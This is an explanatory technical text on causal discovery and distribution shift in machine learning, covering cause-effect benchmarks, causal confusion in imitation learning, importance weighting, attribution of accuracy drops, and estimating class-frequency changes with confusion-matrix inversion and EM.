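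Methods that assume additive noise can do worse than guessing when the noise is not additive. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) reports how RESIT, one such method, performed on sets of 100 synthetic pairs. RESIT got every pair right on the two sets with additive noise, but only 3% right on a set where the cause also changes the size of the noise, and 5% on one where the noise multiplies the effect. Errors this consistent will look like reliable results to an analyst who has one real dataset and doesn't know the true causal direction.

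### Accuracy on real cause-effect pairs

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, collected 100 real pairs of variables with a known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature, from 37 datasets. They assumed that one variable in each pair caused the other, with no confounding, selection or feedback. One of the best methods, based on additive noise, identified the direction correctly for 63 ± 10% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that some methods work, but that statistically significant results would require more pairs.

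The collection now has 108 pairs, and *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes it as the only widely accepted real-world dataset for the problem. Scores have risen, but by less than the published figures suggest. *One Ruler* (2026) points out that papers use between 95 and 108 of the pairs, weight them differently, sometimes leave out cases where the method is unsure, and choose settings after seeing the benchmark results. Its author reran SLOPE, a leading method, forcing a decision on every pair, and it scored 77.2%, compared with a published 82.4%.

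Changing only how a benchmark weights its pairs can change how methods rank. In *FoundCause* (2026), a network pretrained on synthetic causal models scored 76.5% when every pair counted equally, while two specialized methods each scored 60.3%. With the benchmark's own weights, the network scored 68.4%, slightly below the other two methods at 69.8% and 68.9%.

Additive-noise methods also still perform poorly where theory predicts they will. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) tried two versions of a test on 98 of the datasets. The two versions scored 66.3% and 54.1% overall, but about 70% on the pairs they could decide. The undecided pairs had an average correlation of 0.49, which the paper takes as a sign of strong linear relations.

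Some of the success may not reflect causal reasoning, because causes in this collection take discrete values more often than effects do. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) reports that comparing the number of bits needed to describe each variable, while ignoring the relation between them, gives an AUC of 73%. The additive-noise method of 2014 had 74%, under a different protocol. An accuracy of 70% to 77% on these pairs therefore probably overstates how accurate a method would be on a new problem.

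### What experiments and new environments add

Experiments directly separate the possible explanations for a correlation. Mooij and colleagues note that someone with both the observational and the interventional distributions could in principle distinguish causation in either direction from feedback, a hidden confounder and selection by checking which distributions are equal.

Data from a second environment can help reveal causal structure without a deliberate experiment. Suppose more of the clinic's patients start coming from hospital B. A change in one mechanism explains the new figures if the disease causes the cough, whereas every factor would have had to change at once if the cough caused the disease. The first explanation is better if changes usually affect one mechanism at a time, and invariant causal prediction turns this idea into a statistical test. Similarly, when the hospitals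 exchange imaging equipment, the tag can be separated from the hospital because the disease stays common at A after the tag moves to B.

Hidden confounders weaken these inferences. If the unrecorded infection causes both disease and cough and becomes rarer, the probability of a cough given the disease changes, and so does the probability of the disease given a cough. The same pattern could appear if there were no confounder and two mechanisms had changed.

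Training data can still identify some causal arrows when hidden common causes are possible. In the four-variable clinic example, a hidden common cause might explain the association between smoking and disease, so that arrow becomes uncertain. The arrow from disease to cough does not become uncertain, because smoking and coughing are independent among people with the disease. If a hidden factor influenced both disease and cough, conditioning on the disease would open a path from smoking through that factor to the cough, making smoking and coughing dependent in that group.

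### Causal confusion in imitation learning

More inputs can make this problem worse. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed, then acts on its own predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network given the dashboard as input can predict braking from the light, because a driver who is already braking usually continues. But if the network brakes only when the light is on, it never starts to brake when it drives the car itself. A network without the dashboard input has to learn when to brake from other cues, such as a pedestrian in the road.

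de Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. But the policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to act well, or never did. In the game Pong, the extra input gave a lower prediction error on the demonstrations and a lower score in play.

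They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that was given the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that was not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance compared with 269 and having 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6. The researchers who ran the experiment had not attributed the result to causal confusion, so it supports that diagnosis less directly than the tests with an added input.

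*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes a remedy that uses interventions. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of the input features, where each subset represents a guess about what caused the expert's actions. To choose a subset, they either run some of these policies and keep the subset that earns the most reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree.

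*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that these tests used simplified environments with a misleading variable added on purpose, and focuses on the common case where the misleading variable is the past action. Knowing this in advance makes training possible without access to the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead vary the starting state, which experimenters can usually control. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never removes an input that influences the expert.

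### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

de Haan and colleagues show that a policy can fail for lack of causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask about the converse: whether an agent that succeeds under enough shifts must have such knowledge. They measure success by regret, the shortfall in expected payoff relative to the best possible policy, and prove their theorem under these assumptions:

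- The environment follows a causal diagram that includes all common causes. The agent need not observe every variable.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Ordinary prediction meets this condition, but driving does not.
- No single policy is best under every distribution of the environment.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred and has low regret after each one. The shifts include every local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with a fixed function of that value, and every random mixture of such interventions.
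- Whoever reconstructs the causal model knows the payoff function and can see the agent's policy under each shift.

If regret is zero, the policies determine the causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables upstream of the payoff, except in finely tuned cases that have zero probability. If regret is small, they determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack weak arrows. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

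The proof relies on the point at which an agent switches its guess. Suppose an agent at the clinic guesses whether a patient coughs without seeing the patient, and scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. If an experimenter gives everyone the disease, 65% cough, and the best guess is "cough". If the experimenter also suppresses every cough, the best guess is "no cough". If the experimenter uses the first intervention with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, the share of patients who cough is 0.65q, so the agent should switch guesses where 0.65q = 0.5, at q = 0.77. An observer who sees the agent switch there can recover the 65% by calculating 0.5/0.77. A similar procedure with the disease removed gives 35%, and because the two rates differ, the observer can conclude that the disease causes the cough.

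An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If its guesses can be up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, the switch can come anywhere between q = 0.69 and q = 0.85. The observer then knows only that the first cough rate lies between 59% and 72% and the second between 28% and 41%. The observer can still detect the arrow because these ranges do not overlap. At 30 points of regret, the agent could ignore the disease, and the observer could no longer detect the arrow.

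Richens and Everitt conclude that an algorithm for adapting predictors to new populations needs information about the causal direction between the inputs and the label if it is to handle every shift in either one. A single labelled dataset cannot provide this information without further assumptions, but unlabelled inputs from a population where the label's mechanism is known to have changed can, because the distribution of the inputs changes only if the label affects them.

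The theorem concerns an agent that copes with every local intervention on every relevant variable, including variables it never observes. No test of a real system covers anything close to that range of interventions, and a predictor that stays accurate at a few new hospitals may have learned much less. For example, the cough classifier works before and after the exchange of equipment but contains no information about dust. Richens and Everitt also leave out shifts caused by selection or by new variables. When they say that an agent has "learned" a causal model, they mean that an observer could calculate the model from the agent's policies. The model need not exist as a separate component inside the agent.

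A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), considers changes in the goal instead of changes in the environment. An agent that can pursue many goals over several steps must have learned how its actions change the state of the world. But it need not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and an agent that optimizes only the next step need not learn even how its actions change the state. The case for causal knowledge therefore depends on changes in the environment's mechanisms, not only on competence at many tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result on goals to agents that see only part of a random environment.

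### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

Passive data, which a learner receives without acting, can still contain interventions if they record what someone else did. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that a learner can use such records to learn a strategy for discovering causal structure. Suppose an expert always sets each variable in turn, observes the results, and then uses them to reach a goal. A learner can easily copy the experiments because they follow a fixed routine. After following that routine in a new system, the learner has all the information it needs to act well, though it may not be able to use that information.

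They trained an agent to imitate such an expert on systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal diagram changed in every episode. In training, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through common causes. In the tests, E depended most strongly on D or on a path through D. The agent experimented, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a second test with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five marked as relevant, including combinations it had never seen marked together.

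This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because both the training records and the agent's own trials contain interventions. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the agent had to intervene during the test rather than only watch. The set-up was also favourable, because the expert was optimal or near-optimal and demonstrations were unlimited. The agent avoided the brake-light error partly because the diagram changed every episode, so no fixed correlate could substitute for the expert's reasoning.

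Lampinen and colleagues found some of the same ability in a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model could apply an experimental strategy to new cases when its prompt included a few examples with explanations and reasoning.

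## Identifying which part of the distribution has changed

When a predictor loses accuracy in a new environment, the right repair depends on which mechanism changed. The predictor may need reweighted training data, a new estimate of how common each class is, or new labels.

### Kinds of shift

A causal diagram can represent a shift by adding a variable, E, for the environment, which is either training or use. An arrow runs from E to every variable whose mechanism differs between training and use. In the table, X stands for the inputs, Y for the label, U for a hidden confounder, and R for whether a case gets into the dataset.

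| Shift | Diagram | What stays fixed | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | E → X → Y | p(y \| x) | Weight the training cases by their inputs |
| Label shift | E → Y → X | p(x \| y) | Estimate the new class frequencies, then apply Bayes' rule |
| Changed inputs given the label | E → X ← Y | p(y) | Model the change if its form is known, otherwise collect new labels |
| Concept shift | E → Y ← X | p(x) | Collect new labels, or add a feature that accounts for the change |
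| Selection | X → R ← Y | The population before selection | Weight each case by 1 divided by its chance of selection |
| Shifted hidden confounder | E → U, U → X, U → Y | p(x \| u) and p(y \| x, u) | Measure U or a proxy for it |

Schölkopf and colleagues credit Amos Storkey's 2009 account of distribution shift with covering covariate shift, label shift (which he calls prior probability shift), several forms of selection, and a common cause that differs between datasets.

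The third column follows from the rules for reading a diagram. In covariate shift, X is the middle of a chain, so p(y | x) stays the same. When the environment changes the inputs of an anticausal problem, X is a collider, so p(y | x) changes even though the environment has no effect on the label. Assuming covariate shift after an outside change to the inputs therefore means treating all the inputs as causes of the label, as von Kügelgen and colleagues point out.

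Concept shift is defined as a change in p(y | x), whatever the cause, so label shift, selection and a shifted confounder usually meet the definition too. The concept shift row in the table covers only the narrower case in which the mechanism that produces the label changed.

### One change in the inputs, two answers

Suppose 20% of people in the training data have a disease. A yes/no feature X is present in 90% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. Overall, 34% of people in the training data have X, and 53% of those also have the disease. In the population where the predictor is used, 55% of people have X, and nobody has recorded any diagnoses.

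If X is a cause, such as exposure to a chemical, the simplest explanation is that more people are now exposed. The chemical is as harmful as before, so the probability of disease given exposure stays at 0.53.

If X is an effect, such as a fever, the simplest explanation is that the disease has spread. The two fever rates stay the same, so the new prevalence π satisfies

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.55

which gives π = 0.5. The probability of disease given a fever is now 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.82.

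A third possible explanation for fever is that another illness, like the cold in the earlier cough example, has raised the fever rate to 46% among people without the disease. In that case, the disease is no more common than before, and the probability of disease given a fever falls to 0.33. The last column of the table gives the error rate of a classifier that diagnoses the disease whenever X is present.

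| | X present | Have the disease | P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 34% | 20% | 0.53 | 18% |
| Use, covariate shift | 55% | 30% | 0.53 | 27% |
| Use, label shift | 55% | 50% | 0.82 | 15% |
| Use, more fevers without the disease | 55% | 20% | 0.33 | 39% |

The unlabelled data are the same in the last three rows, so they cannot show which shift occurred or whether the classifier got better or worse. They can sometimes rule out an explanation, though. Under label shift, the share of people with a fever must lie between 20% and 90%, so a share of 95% would mean something else had changed.

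Knowing the causal direction isn't always enough to tell which part of the distribution has changed. Fever is an effect of the disease, but if researchers simply recruit more people with fevers, the probability of disease given a fever stays at 0.53. They selected people by fever (X) alone, so among people with the same X, selection doesn't depend on disease (Y).

Selection that depends on both variables can change both p(y | x) and p(x | y). Suppose a clinic's records cover everyone in the original population who has a fever or the disease, but only a quarter of the people with neither. The risk of disease among people without a fever is then 11% in the records, compared with 3% in the population, and the fever rate among people without the disease is 50% instead of 20%. Counting each recorded person with neither four times corrects both distributions, but the clinic has to know that it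 missed three quarters of this group.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. Each training case gets the weight

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Since p(y | x) is the same in both environments, multiplying the training distribution by w(x) gives the joint distribution at deployment. The average of the training losses, weighted by w(x), therefore estimates the average loss at deployment without new labels.

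In the chemical example, exposed people get a weight of 0.55/0.34 = 1.62 and unexposed people get 0.45/0.66 = 0.68. In training, the classifier wrongly diagnoses 16% of people, all exposed, and misses the disease in 2%, all unexposed. The weighted error is 16% × 1.62 + 2% × 0.68 = 27%, which matches the table. Applying the same weights to the fever example after a label shift also gives 27%, but the true error there is 15%.

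The predictor can also be trained to minimize the weighted loss. This helps when the family of functions is too simple to fit well everywhere. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve will follow it most closely where most of the weight lies. Weighting makes no difference in the chemical example with enough data, because the predictor can estimate the risk separately for exposed and unexposed people.

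Estimating the two densities is hard when there are many inputs, so a common alternative is to train a domain classifier, which predicts a case's environment from its inputs. If the two samples are equally large, 61.8% of the exposed people in the combined data come from the new population, and the density ratio is again 0.618/0.382, or 1.62. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that when the inputs include both causes and effects of the label, and only the distribution of the causes has changed, weighting by the causes is enough.

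Importance weighting works badly when the two populations differ a lot. If 1% of the training cases were exposed, compared with 50% in use, each exposed case would get a weight of 50 and each unexposed case a weight of about 0.5. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², 1,000 training cases would then have an effective sample size of about 40. If nobody in training was exposed, no weighting can supply the missing information.

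### Checking whether the data have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same distribution. With 200 people from each population, the gap between 34% and 55% is more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. According to *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022), the usual practice with tabular data (data in rows and columns) is to compare the mean of each feature in the two environments.

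Comparing the mean of each feature can miss a disastrous shift, such as the exchange of imaging equipment in the clinic example. After the exchange, half the scans still had a tag, half the patients still smoked and half still coughed. But the relation between the tag and coughing changed, and the share of tagged patients who coughed fell from 59% to 41%. A domain classifier given both of these features can use this change to identify whether a patient was scanned before or after the exchange with 59% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If the records contained only smoking and the tag, no test on the inputs would detect the exchange.

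Comparing means can also flag too many changes. If more of the clinic's patients come from hospital B, the averages for hospital, tag, disease and cough all shift, though only one mechanism has changed. With enough data, a two-sample test will detect differences too small to matter.

A small labelled sample from the new population is much more informative. Among 50 people with the feature X from the earlier example, about 26 would have the disease under covariate shift, about 41 under label shift, and about 16 if there were extra fevers. Fifty diagnoses are usually enough to tell these apart, though far too few to train a new predictor in most problems. The sample has to be random among people with X, or selection will distort the proportion who have the disease.

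### Attributing a change in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a change in error between the inputs and the relation of the label to the inputs. The difficulty is that the two environments' relations can be compared only for inputs that occur in both. They therefore define a shared distribution of inputs, with p for training and q for use:

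s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

It is high where both environments have many cases, and a domain classifier supplies the weights needed to estimate it. The change in error is then the sum of three steps:

1. Move from the training inputs to the shared inputs and keep the old p(y | x). A large increase means that the new population has more of the cases the predictor already found hard, and reweighting may help.
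2. Keep the shared inputs and switch to the new p(y | x). A large increase calls for new labels or different features.
3. Move from the shared inputs to the new population's inputs and keep the new p(y | x). A large increase means that the predictor does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training, so the remedy is to collect more of those.

In the chemical example, the error rises by 9.2 percentage points, and the three steps contribute 4.4, 0 and 4.8. Cai and colleagues caution that the split between the first and third steps can be somewhat arbitrary. In the fever example, the steps contribute +4.4, −8.2 and +0.8 after the label shift. The second contribution is the largest in magnitude, even though the disease causes fever just as often as before. The method also allows the label to be used in place of the inputs, so an analyst who suspected label shift could repeat the calculation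 that way, and the second step would then be zero.

Cai and colleagues tried the method on predicting employment from US census data. A model trained in West Virginia was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, attributes the drop to a missing feature, education. Cai and colleagues also constructed a shift by training a model only on people aged 25 or under and then applying it to the general population. The method correctly attributed the drop in performance to the third step.

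Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, instead attribute the change in a predictor's error to individual causal mechanisms. They start from the causal diagram and consider every combination of old and new mechanisms, using importance weighting to estimate the predictor's error under each. Each mechanism's share of the change is its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. They calculate it as the change in error when that mechanism switches to its new form, averaged over all the orders in which the mechanisms could switch.

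Suppose exposure to the chemical rises from 34% to 55% while a treatment lowers the risk among exposed people from 53% to 40%. The error of diagnosing by exposure then rises by 16.4 points. The change in exposure adds 9.2 points when applied first and 12.0 when applied second, so its share is the average, 10.6. The change in risk adds 4.4 points when applied first and 7.1 when applied second, so its share is 5.8. The treatment increases the classifier's error even though it makes people healthier, because more of the positive diagnoses are now wrong.

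Which mechanism a change in error is attributed to depends on the causal diagram. Zhang and colleagues show this with two variables, X and Y, one of which equals the other plus noise, and a predictor that estimates Y as a fixed multiple of X. If the multiple is ½ and the mean of the cause moves from 1 to 3, the average squared error rises by 2 whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The rise is attributed to the mechanism for X if X is the cause and to the mechanism for Y if Y is the cause, but we can't tell which from the rise itself.

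The method assumes a known diagram with every variable observed, mechanisms that shift independently, and new conditions that stay within the range of the training data. Each additional mechanism doubles the number of combinations, so large diagrams need approximations. The assumption that every variable is observed is the most worrying, because missing variables seem to be a common reason predictors fail on tabular data.

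### How common concept shift is in tabular data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how often p(y | x) changes in practice. They trained 22 kinds of algorithm, in more than 86,000 configurations, on five datasets covering income, changes of address, public health insurance, traffic accidents and taxi rides. Most of the shifts were between US states or between cities. For each pair of environments, they applied the method of Cai and colleagues to the best configuration of XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees.

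The seven main examples include one artificial shift, which changes the mix of ages within California. The last column gives R², which measures how well accuracy in the training environment predicted accuracy in the new one across all configurations.

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to p(y \| x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride length, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
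| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

A change in p(y | x) accounted for more than half of the fall in accuracy in 87.2% of 169 pairs, and for more than 60% of the fall in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for pairs "primarily" affected, without a threshold.) It is not clear which pairs were counted. The paper describes them as pairs that lost more than 8 points, but 169 is also the total number of natural pairs in the main settings, including one for New York that lost only 6.4 points.

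Where p(y | x) changed most, accuracy in the training environment poorly predicted accuracy in the new one, and the ranking of algorithms varied from one shift to the next. Algorithms designed for robustness had no consistent advantage. Choosing an algorithm's settings with a small labelled sample from the new environment helped more than using a robust algorithm.

Even when a change in p(y | x) accounts for a large share of a fall in accuracy, the label's own mechanism may not have changed. Liu and colleagues suspect missing features. To examine the fall in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico, they trained a model in each place and looked for the people whose predictions differed most between the two. Many were college-educated people in jobs such as management, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added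 a feature for English proficiency from the census. The fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Probably, then, most of this concept shift was a change in how many people speak English well, while the relation between income and the full set of features was more stable.

The same feature made no significant difference between California and South Dakota. In a separate trial, adding 250 labelled cases from the group where the models disagreed improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random cases from there did. Liu and colleagues present these results as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

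Two later papers support the main result. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the same study, extends it to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in p(y | x) are still the most common, and the robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 7,650 pairs from the three census tasks and also found such changes more common in tabular data. But the three papers share authors and rely heavily on the same census data, so they are not independent confirmation. The original five datasets included nothing from medicine.

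Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what an annotator needs to decide the label. That is plausible for photographs of animals but less so for chest X-rays. The hospitals in the pneumonia study differed in both prevalence and labelling, and both differences change the probability of the label given the image unless the X-ray fully determines the diagnosis.

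## Estimating and correcting a change in class frequencies

Label shift is the natural first assumption in anticausal problems. If it holds, an analyst can correct a predictor without new labels or retraining. The correction requires the new class frequencies, which the analyst can estimate from unlabelled data.

Suppose a classifier screens for a disease that 10% of people in the training data have. It flags 80% of people with the disease (cases) and 10% of people without it (non-cases). In a new population, where nobody has a diagnosis yet, it flags 31% of people.

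### Correcting the probabilities with Bayes' rule

Write p for the training distribution and q for the new one. By Bayes' rule, p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y). Under label shift q(x | y) equals p(x | y), so

q(y | x) = q(y) · p(x | y) / q(x) = p(y | x) · [q(y) / p(y)] · [p(x) / q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. The correction therefore multiplies each class's old probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old frequency, then rescales.

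Suppose the new prevalence is 30%. The ratio is 0.30/0.10 = 3 for cases and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for non-cases. A person whom the classifier gave a probability of 0.50 now gets

0.50 × 3 / (0.50 × 3 + 0.50 × 0.78) = 0.79

Anyone with an old probability above 0.21 is now more likely than not to have the disease. Without the correction, a rule that acts on probabilities above one half would miss many cases.

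The same ratios can serve as weights for retraining. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) prefer to correct the outputs, partly because retraining deep networks with importance weights works less well than expected.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

The share of people a classifier flags is a poor estimate of prevalence. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia and it flagged about 0.1%. In January it flags 5%. If it catches half of all cases, half of its August flags were false alarms, so its false-alarm rate was about 0.05%. At that rate, nearly all the January flags are real cases, and the prevalence is about 10%.

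The calculation works because a classifier's output depends only on the inputs. If the inputs given the label have the same distribution as before, so do the predictions given the label. The screening classifier still flags 80% of cases and 10% of non-cases, so the new prevalence π follows from the same kind of equation as in the fever example:

0.31 = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π)

which gives π = (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.30.

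With more than two classes there is one such equation for each predicted class. The confusion matrix holds the share of training cases with each combination of predicted class i and true class j. If w(j) is the ratio of class j's new frequency to its old one, then

q(predicted i) = Σⱼ p(predicted i, true j) · w(j)

For the screening classifier the two equations are 0.31 = 0.08·w(case) + 0.09·w(non-case) and 0.69 = 0.02·w(case) + 0.81·w(non-case). Solving them means inverting the matrix, and the solution is the ratios 3 and 0.78 used above. Epidemiologists had used this kind of estimator since the 1960s. Lipton and colleagues, who call it black box shift estimation, added error bounds and applied it to neural networks. Their procedure has these steps:

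1. Split the labelled data in two and train the classifier on one half.
2. Measure the confusion matrix on the other half.
3. Run the classifier on unlabelled cases from the new population and count its predictions.
4. Solve the equations for the ratios. If the matrix is too close to having no inverse, set every ratio to 1, which means no correction.
5. Replace negative ratios, which sampling noise can produce for rare classes, with zero.
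6. Retrain with the ratios as weights.

The estimate is identifiable if the distribution of inputs given the label stays the same, every class in the new population occurs in the training data, and the confusion matrix is invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, and its probabilities can be wrong. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever the classifier flags cases and non-cases at different rates.

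Under the same conditions, the frequencies of the predicted classes change if and only if the true class frequencies have changed. Lipton and colleagues use this to test for label shift by comparing predictions instead of inputs, which avoids comparing high-dimensional data. On images of handwritten digits, with half of the 5s removed from the training data, their test detected the shift more often than a leading test on the images.

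### Near-singular matrices and regularization

The calculation divides by 0.70, the gap between the two flag rates. In a sample of 1,000 people, the flagged share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 2.1 points. Suppose a much weaker classifier flags 30% of cases and 25% of non-cases. At a prevalence of 30%, it flags 26.5% of people, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Dividing by the gap of 0.05 gives a standard error of 28 points for the estimated prevalence.

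Errors in the matrix grow in the same way, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also notes. If the analyst measures the weak classifier's false-alarm rate as 26% instead of 25%, the estimated prevalence falls from 30% to 12.5%.

Lipton and colleagues prove a bound for any number of classes. With n labelled cases, m unlabelled ones and k classes, and with high probability once n is large enough, the squared error of the estimated ratios is at most

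(constant / σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

Here σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero when the matrix has no inverse. It is small if the classifier confuses two classes. It is also small if one class is rare, even if the classifier is perfect. The term ‖w‖² is large when a rare class has become common. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend training on equal numbers of each class if the developer can choose which cases to label.

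They also suggest ways to proceed when the matrix has no inverse. One is to average the predicted probabilities instead of counting predicted classes, since a rare class may never be the top prediction but still get a higher probability when it is present. Another is to merge the classes that the classifier cannot separate. This loses the individual frequencies of the merged classes but keeps accurate estimates for the others.

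Regularization instead pulls the estimate towards no shift. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2019) add a penalty on the distance of the ratios from 1, in a method called regularized learning under label shifts (RLLS). A simplified version for the weak classifier chooses the π that minimizes

(0.265 − 0.25 − 0.05π)² + 0.01(π − 0.10)²

The minimum is at π = 0.14. Sampling noise now moves the estimate by about 6 points instead of 28, but the estimate is 16 points too low on average. With the good classifier, the same penalty lowers the estimate only from 0.300 to 0.296. Regularization therefore makes an uninformative classifier less risky to use, but it cannot supply the missing information about class frequencies.

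### Maximum likelihood by expectation maximization

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, look for the class frequencies under which the new inputs are most probable. Their method uses the classifier's probabilities and repeats two steps, an instance of the general algorithm called expectation maximization (EM):

1. Start with the training frequencies as the current estimate.
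2. Correct every new case's probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new cases to get the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the screening classifier gives one probability to everyone it flags and another to everyone else. In training, 47% of flagged people and 2.4% of the others had the disease, so the initial probabilities are 0.47 and 0.024. In the new data, 31% of people are flagged, so the average probability is 0.31 × 0.47 + 0.69 × 0.024 = 0.16. Correcting the probabilities for a prevalence of 0.16 gives 0.61 and 0.04, and their average, weighted the same way, is 0.22. The next estimates are 0.25, 0.28 and 0.29, and they converge to 0.30.

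This is the answer that inversion gave, because both calculations used only the flags. The log-likelihood per person, apart from a constant, is

0.31 · log(0.10 + 0.70π) + 0.69 · log(0.90 − 0.70π)

and it is highest where the predicted flag share, 0.10 + 0.70π, equals 0.31. Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local peak. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so any peak that EM finds is the global maximum.

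Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with equal numbers of two classes, then applied it to samples of 1,000 with different class frequencies. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True share of the first class | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
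| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Correction with EM recovered most of the available accuracy even where the estimated share was several points off. Both methods gave estimates too close to 50%, and the confusion matrix method did worse. This may be partly because Saerens and colleagues measured the matrix on the training data, where a network usually looks more accurate than it is on new cases. If a classifier is right 87% of the time but appears to be right 95% of the time, inverting the matrix turns a true share of 10% into an estimate of 17%. Lipton and colleagues avoid this error by holding out half the labelled data.

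### Why maximum likelihood needs calibrated probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 47% of the people it gives a probability of 0.47 should have the disease. Neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the screening classifier gives 0.90 to the people it flags and 0.01 to everyone else, although the right figures are still 0.47 and 0.024. Inversion is unaffected, since the flags are the same. But EM estimates a prevalence of 18% instead of 10%, even in a population identical to the training data.

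The error arises because the average prediction in training was 16%, but only 10% of people had the disease. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, when there is no shift, EM returns the training frequencies only if the analyst sets them to the average prediction instead of the share of labels. With that change, EM correctly finds no shift in the example. But if prevalence really rises to 30%, EM multiplies the weight of cases by 1.9 instead of 3, so the predictions still need to be calibrated.

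Accuracy can depend greatly on whether the training frequencies come from the labels or from the network's average predictions. Alexandari and colleagues adapted a network that grades diabetic eye disease to a sample in which the share of healthy eyes was 50% instead of 73%. They first adjusted the network's confidence by temperature scaling, a common method that divides all its raw scores by one number. Using the labels then lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points, whereas using the average predictions raised it by about 2.7. Temperature scaling can make a network less confident overall, but it often leaves the network predicting some classes too frequently. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds an adjustable constant for each class, and with this method the two choices gave the same accuracy.

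The next table shows the median squared error of the estimated ratios in several of their experiments. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The last column gives the error of RLLS when it uses averaged probabilities and the same bias-corrected calibration.

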